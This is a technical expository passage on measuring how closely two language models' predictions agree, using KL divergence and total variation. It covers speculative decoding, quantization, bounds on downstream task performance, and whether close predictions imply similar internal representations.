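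Felicio tested whether TV measured on fixed text predicts acceptance during generation, using 43 pairs of models on grade-school mathematics problems. The drafter was a compressed copy of the target in 23 pairs and a smaller model from the same family in the other 20. The average TV predicted the acceptance probability with a mean error of 1.3% for the compressed copies and 1.0% for the smaller models. So at least on this task, an average over contexts in a fixed text also holds closely for the contexts that arise during generation.

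Speculative decoding also removes the problem of the unknown floor, because the target model generates the text. The drafter's excess loss on that text is exactly KL(target||drafter), averaged over contexts. If the excess is 0.1 nats per token, Pinsker's inequality limits the average TV to about 0.22, so the average acceptance probability is at least about 78%.

These pairs are not a representative sample of language models. Developers choose or train a drafter to imitate its target, and Sharma trains directly for low TV, because minimising TV in a fixed context maximises the chance of acceptance. Two models from unrelated projects would probably have a lower acceptance rate.

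### How much each inequality gives away

Felicio's measurements also show how loose the steps from KL divergence to average TV are in practice. The main study covers 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The alterations include quantization, deleting parameters or whole layers, and adding random noise. For each copy, Felicio splits the relation between average TV and average KL into two factors:

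average TV = c × J × √(average KL).

Pinsker's inequality limits c to at most 0.707. Jensen's inequality limits J to at most 1, which it reaches only when the divergence is the same in every context. The measured values of c were between 0.44 and 0.51, so Pinsker's inequality alone overstates the TV by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6. J varied much more, from 0.31 to 0.82. It was typically 0.75 on natural text and 0.38 on mathematics problems, where most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence.

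An average KL divergence of 0.1 nats would mean an average TV of about 0.11 on natural text, where c is 0.48, and about 0.06 on the mathematics problems. The guaranteed limit is 0.22 in both cases. This makes KL unreliable for comparing disagreement across different texts. Felicio compared pairs of altered models across different base models and texts, and in 11% of the pairs, the model with the smaller KL divergence had changed more of its top tokens. The model with the smaller TV had changed more of them in only 1% of the pairs.

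We can use these factors to guess the TV between two of the largest Delphi models. Their disagreement of 0.080 nats per token corresponds to a KL divergence of about 0.16, which gives an average TV of about 0.14 if we use the factors' values for natural text. That is half the limit from the spread and about a sixth of the limit from the losses. The guess assumes that the factors for altered copies also apply to separate training runs, which Felicio did not test.

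The study also found that the share of contexts in which the top token changes is close to the average TV. The median ratio of that share to the average TV was 1.05, rising to 1.21 on natural text. No theorem requires them to be close, since the margin rule would allow many more changes. At a ratio of 1.21, an average TV of 0.14 would mean that the two Delphi models have different top tokens in about one context in six.

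### Where the divergence is concentrated

J also indicates how widely the divergence is spread across the text. If the divergence were equal on a share w of the tokens and zero on the rest, J would be √w. The value of J for natural text corresponds to a share of 56%, and the value for the mathematics problems to 14%.

Real divergences vary more smoothly than that, so their most extreme values are higher. By Markov's inequality, the 99th percentile of the per-token divergence is at most 100 times the mean. If the divergence followed a log-normal distribution, which is often used for quantities with a long upper tail, the J values of 0.75 on natural text and 0.38 on the mathematics problems would put the 99th percentile at about 11 and 13 times the mean, respectively. The 99.9th percentile would be about 34 and 110 times the mean. These multiples are calculated from J under the log-normal assumption,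 not measured.

The tail of the divergence distribution may add little to the mean when comparing compression methods. *ApexQuant* (2026) reports both the mean divergence and the 99.9th percentile for several quantization methods, and the two measures agree on the best two methods in seven of eight comparisons. Loss is much less useful for this comparison. At four bits, the methods' perplexities (the exponentials of their losses) differed by at most 8%, or about 0.08 nats of loss, while their mean divergences from the original model differed by a factor of 3.5.

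Tokens in the tail can matter a lot even though they are few. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compares a 16-bit reasoning model with its 3-bit version on competition mathematics, with both given the same preceding text. The average divergence was highest where the 3-bit model produced words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", which begin a new line of thought, and low for tokens that carry out the mathematics. The 3-bit model produced more of these words, so differences at relatively few points changed the course of its answers.

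Reinforcement learning can concentrate the changes even further. In the comparison that found almost no divergence at most token positions, *Sparse but Critical* also varied the limit on how far a single training update could raise a token's probability. The stricter limit produced larger changes at fewer positions.

Models from separate training runs seem to differ more evenly across tokens than a model and its fine-tuned version do, since the latter pair can be almost identical at the typical token. In Fehlauer and colleagues' sample of tokens, the largest divergence between runs was only about seven times the median. However, the models were small, and the figures are averages over several pairs of seeds, which smooths out the extremes.

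## Whether close predictions imply close task performance or close internal representations

People who compare language models usually want to know more than how close the next-token probabilities are, such as whether the models would do equally well at a task or represent text in the same way internally. A small TV distance guarantees similar results on tasks where the answer comes straight from the next-token probabilities. It guarantees much less about long answers or performance after further training, and on its own guarantees nothing about internal representations.

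### Classification as sentence completion

*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) gave the first formal link between a language model's loss and its usefulness for other tasks. The paper studied text classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. This task becomes sentence completion if one adds "This movie is" to the end of the review and compares the model's probabilities for words such as "good" and "boring".

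The comparison is a linear function of the next-token distribution. Give each token y a weight v(y), such as +1 for "good", −1 for "boring" and 0 for everything else, and calculate the score Σ v(y)·p(y). A review is classified as positive if its score is positive. Saunshi and colleagues call a task natural if such a score, calculated from the true distribution, solves it well. Specifically, a task is (τ, B)-natural if some set of weights between −B and B gives an average classification loss of at most τ. The loss can be the hinge loss, which is zero if the score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1, and otherwise equals the amount by which the score falls short of that margin.

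B has to be large when the words that distinguish the classes are improbable. If "good" and "boring" together have a probability of 0.1, weights of ±1 can't produce a score larger than 0.1, and a score of 1 requires weights of at least 10. Prompts may help because they make these words more probable. Without a prompt, the most likely tokens after a review are those that begin a new sentence, such as "The".

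To test the idea, they trained linear classifiers on the output probabilities of a small GPT-2 model and on its 768 internal features. The table gives the percentage of texts each classifier got right, with a fully fine-tuned model for comparison.

| Task | At most 30 token probabilities | One or two tokens per class | Internal features | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 82.6 | 78.7 | 87.5 | 91.4 |
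| Film reviews with a prompt | 85.4 | 79.1 | 89.4 | 92.3 |
| News, 4 topics | 83.8 | 75.4 | 90.7 | 94.5 |
| News with a prompt | 86.1 | 75.1 | 91.1 | 94.4 |

A few probabilities are enough to get most of these texts right, so the naturalness assumption is reasonable here. But the internal features did better in every row, which the theory does not fully explain.

### From excess loss to classification loss

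Suppose we calculate the score from a model's distribution q instead of p. The score changes by

|Σ v(y)[q(y) − p(y)]| ≤ B·Σ |q(y) − p(y)| = 2B·TV(p, q) ≤ √(2B²·KL(p||q)),

where the last step is Pinsker's inequality. The classification loss changes by no more than the score does. Averaging over contexts then gives the theorem that Saunshi and colleagues prove for a model with excess loss ε:

classification loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε/γ).

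The factor γ accounts for the mismatch between the task's text and the training text. No context is more than 1/γ times as common in the task as in training, so 1/γ is the factor C from the earlier discussion of changing texts. If film reviews make up a thousandth of the training text, the square root is about 32 times larger, to cover the case where a model makes all its errors on reviews. A refined version of the theorem replaces γ with a coefficient that depends on the model's actual errors and is close to 1 if those errors are unrelated to the context.

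The theorem supports the intuition that lower loss should help with classification, but its bound is too loose to be of much use for current models. Even in the most favourable case, with B and γ both equal to 1, the largest Delphi model's excess of 0.63 nats allows up to 1.12 of added classification loss, which is more than the total hinge loss of 1 for a classifier whose score is always zero. If B is 10 and γ is 0.01, guaranteeing an added loss below 0.1 requires an excess below 0.0000005 nats.

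### Two models on the same task

We can compare two models without the true distribution by applying the same inequality to q1 and q2. With the same weights, their scores differ by at most 2B·TV(q1, q2). If each model gets its own best weights between −B and B, their average classification losses still differ by at most 2B times the average TV on the task's text. τ doesn't appear in this bound, so the task doesn't have to be natural. Two models whose predictions are close on the task's text must therefore do about equally well, even if both do badly.

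When two models answer a question by sampling one token, their chances of being right differ by at most the TV between their next-token distributions, because giving a right answer is an event. If their excess cross-entropies on the questions add up to 0.01 nats, their average accuracies can differ by at most 10 percentage points.

This guarantee weakens quickly for longer answers. At the same excess per token, the limit for a 100-token answer is 80 percentage points.

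It also fails when a small difference in probability decides the answer. Suppose that after a review, one model gives "good" a probability of 0.012 and "boring" 0.008, and another gives them the reverse. The models classify the review differently, but the TV between them is only 0.004 and their combined excess loss could be as low as 0.0008 nats. Multiple-choice tests often rescale the probabilities of the permitted answers to add up to 1. Here, rescaling gives 0.6 and 0.4 for one model and 0.4 and 0.6 for the other, a TV of 0.2, which is fifty times the original. A small TV guarantees agreement only where the score is far enough from zero. If one model's score is at least m from zero, any model that decides the other way is at a TV of at least m/(2B) from it. The margin rule for top tokens is a special case of this bound.

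Repeated attempts also magnify small differences. If the TV between two models' complete responses is 0.01, one model could solve a problem 0.1% of the time and the other 1.1%. Given 100 attempts each, they would succeed at least once about 10% and 67% of the time. Chen and colleagues prove that success over N attempts depends on the coverage profile, the share of good responses to which a model assigns far too little probability. The guarantee they derive from KL divergence alone is very weak, because the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the divergence divided by the tolerated error. For a 200-token response with a divergence of 10 nats and a tolerated error of 10%, that is about e^100 attempts. They also cite five studies in which better next-token prediction did not reliably lead to better performance after further training.

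### Equal loss, different results on new tasks

In one of those studies, *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) directly challenged the idea that loss explains usefulness. They generated text from sources whose true probabilities they could calculate: a random grammar, a hidden Markov model, and an existing language model restricted to 2,000 common tokens. They then used this text to train masked language models, which fill in a missing token instead of predicting the next one, until the loss was almost at its known minimum.

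Models with nearly the same loss differed in accuracy on classification tasks. Accuracy kept rising with more training after the loss had levelled off, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Some models were also trained with an extra objective designed to damage their performance on new tasks without raising the loss, and these did worse.

They also trained a linear classifier directly on the true probabilities, the ideal case in the theory of natural tasks, and it did worse than one trained on a trained model's features. So the features must make something useful available that the probabilities do not, as the GPT-2 results also suggested.

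Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to flatness, meaning how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. Among models with the same loss, the flatter ones did better on new tasks, and the researchers prove that the noise in ordinary training favours flat solutions. All of this evidence comes from simplified text, since they judged that bringing a model so close to the lowest possible loss on real text would take too much compute.

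None of these results contradicts the bound for two models, which covers only scores calculated from output probabilities. Liu and colleagues trained their classifiers on internal features or fine-tuned the whole network. To extend the bound to such uses, we would need to know whether models with similar outputs also have similar features.

### When equal predictions force equivalent representations

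Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study this question for models that calculate their final probabilities in a particular way. The model turns a context x into a list of M numbers, the embedding f(x). Each token y has its own list of M numbers, the unembedding g(y). The token's logit is the inner product of the two lists, and

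q(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

with the sum over all tokens y′. Language models such as GPT-2 work this way, and so do many image classifiers. The results concern only this last representation, not the layers before it.

Embeddings can differ without affecting any prediction. For example, we could double the first number in every embedding and halve the first number in every unembedding, which leaves every inner product the same. We can cancel any invertible linear map of the embeddings by changing the unembeddings in this way, so we can at most hope to show that two models' embeddings are equal up to such a map.

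If the predictions are exactly equal in every context, they are. This result, called linear identifiability, comes from earlier work, including a 2021 paper by Roeder, Metz and Kingma. The proof compares each token with a fixed reference token y0, which removes the denominator:

ln[q(y|x)/q(y0|x)] = f(x)·[g(y) − g(y0)].

Equal predictions make the left side the same for both models. Choosing M tokens y gives M linear equations relating f(x) to the other model's embedding f′(x), with the same coefficients in every context. If the M differences g(y) − g(y0) are linearly independent, we can solve the equations to get f(x) = A·f′(x) for one fixed matrix A. A is invertible if the embeddings also vary in all M dimensions. These conditions are easy to meet when a model has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and embeddings with 768 dimensions, as the small GPT-2 does.

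This seems to conflict with what Liu and colleagues found. If two models' embeddings differ only by an invertible linear map, any linear classifier on one has an exact equivalent on the other, so their accuracies should be equal. But the loss of a masked model constrains its output only at the masked position, while Liu and colleagues' classifiers used the features at every position. The larger and smaller models also had different architectures, and none of the trained models reached the floor exactly, which matters a great deal.

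### Nearly equal predictions from different representations

The proof of linear identifiability uses the logarithms of the probabilities, so a token with a probability of one in a billion counts as much as the most likely one. KL divergence weights each token by its probability, so such unlikely tokens barely affect it. Nielsen and colleagues use this difference to prove that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map relates their embeddings.

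The construction gives every unembedding the same length, ρ, and points each context's embedding more towards the correct token's unembedding than towards any other. It makes a second model by swapping the unembeddings of some tokens and moving the embeddings of the corresponding contexts with them, so each embedding keeps the same angle to its correct token's unembedding. As ρ grows, both models become certain of the same tokens and the KL divergence between them approaches zero, but neither model's embeddings change.

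In a version with four tokens and two dimensions, the first model's unembeddings for tokens a, b, c and d point east, north, west and south. There are four equally common contexts, one for each token, and each context's embedding has length 1 and points in the same direction as the correct token's unembedding. The second model swaps the directions of c and d, so c and its context point south, and d and its context point west.

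No linear map turns the first set of embeddings into the second. Such a map would have to leave east and north unchanged, because the contexts for a and b have the same embeddings in both models, and any linear map that does this also leaves west and south unchanged. The best linear map accounts for only half the variance in the second model's embeddings, whatever the value of ρ.

The predictions are nevertheless almost the same. In the context for a, the first model's logits for the four tokens are ρ, 0, −ρ and 0, and the second model's are ρ, 0, 0 and −ρ. The models disagree only about which of two improbable tokens is less probable. The KL divergence between them is

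ρ(1 − e^−ρ)/(e^ρ + 2 + e^−ρ),

and it is the same in the other three contexts. It is 0.129 nats when ρ is 3 but only 0.00045 when ρ is 10, where the TV is 0.000045.

In a simulation of the same kind by Nielsen and colleagues, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as ρ rose from 3 to 18. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when two sets of embeddings are linearly related and 0 when they have no linear relation, never exceeded 0.001.

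When each input has only one correct label, two models can both have a loss arbitrarily close to zero and still have embeddings that are far from linearly related. Real text often allows several next tokens, but most of the vocabulary is implausible in any given context, which leaves the embeddings similar freedom to differ. The theorem shows that such pairs of models exist, but not that training produces them.

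### What trained image classifiers show

Nielsen and colleagues trained ten networks, differing only in their random seeds, to sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes. Each network had two embedding dimensions, so the clusters formed by the classes could be plotted. Cats were next to dogs and automobiles next to trucks in every network, but other neighbours varied. Trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one network, and between automobiles and horses in another.

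Those two networks had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. The rearranged clusters resemble the construction, but the KL divergence between the networks was about 1.13 nats, nearly as large as either loss, so their predictions were not close. The experiment therefore shows that models with nearly equal losses can have different representations, but not that models with nearly equal predictions can. Two dimensions also force ten classes into a ring, where each has only two neighbours, while language models have far more dimensions.

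### Distances that take improbable tokens into account

A distance that gives improbable tokens more weight can guarantee similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues propose one based on log-probabilities. For each token, they rescale each model's log-probabilities by how much they vary between inputs, then measure how much the difference between the models still varies. They do the same for each input across tokens, and the distance is essentially the largest result. If it is at most δ, the dissimilarity between the representations, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mδ, where M is the number of dimensions. With 768 dimensions, this bound is below the maximum dissimilarity of 1 only if δ is below 0.00065.

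The follow-up paper, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, uses a simpler distance, the root mean square distance between the two models' lists of logits, after shifting each list to average zero. They prove that a small logit distance also guarantees linearly similar representations. If both models give every token a probability of at least some τ, KL divergence limits the logit distance:

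(logit distance)² ≤ [4(ln τ)²/τ] × KL.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the minimum probability τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. If only one of the models has such a minimum, there is still a limit, but it is weaker. In the four-token example, the logit distance is √2·ρ, which rises from 4.2 to 14.1 as the KL divergence falls from 0.129 to 0.00045.

The difference matters for distillation, in which developers train a student model to imitate a teacher. Nielsen and colleagues trained students on images of 33 kinds of bird, some to match the teacher's probabilities in KL divergence and others to match its logits. Both groups identified the birds with similar accuracy (93% and 92%). The teacher's embeddings also encoded attributes such as crest colour, which a linear classifier could identify 92% of the time. With the students' embeddings, the classifier's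 accuracy was 72% to 75% for those trained on logits but only 6% for those trained on KL divergence. Guessing would give 3%.

Equal accuracy on one task is therefore weak evidence about whether another task can be solved from the same features. The experiment's evidence about closeness in KL divergence is less clear, because the students trained on logits also ended up closer to the teacher by that measure.

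### Whether larger models grow more alike

Experiments also suggest that training makes representations more alike than the theorem requires. In the 2025 paper, Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks to classify points in a plane by their angle, with layers between 16 and 256 units wide and 20 seeds for each width. They kept the networks that were over 90% accurate. Wider networks were closer to each other in the distance based on log-probabilities, varied less, and had more similar representations. So training large networks may tend not to produce pairs like those in the construction, even though such pairs exist.

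This fits the Platonic representation hypothesis (Huh and colleagues, 2024), which holds that models are converging on a shared representation. Support for it depends on the measure of similarity. Nielsen and colleagues report in the 2026 paper that Huh and colleagues found only limited convergence with standard linear measures, but more with one that checks whether two models give the same inputs the same nearest neighbours.

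The two measures can give different results on the swapping construction. If each token has many contexts clustered around it, the second model moves each cluster as a whole. Most contexts keep their nearest neighbours, so the neighbour measure would show close agreement even though no linear map fits. Two models could therefore group the same contexts together but arrange the groups differently. A small KL divergence does not guarantee even this shared grouping, which is a weaker kind of similarity than a linear fit and so perhaps a more likely one.

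Neither of the two papers by Nielsen and colleagues tests language models. The Delphi models trained with different seeds would be a natural first test, since their disagreement is already known and their embeddings could be compared directly.
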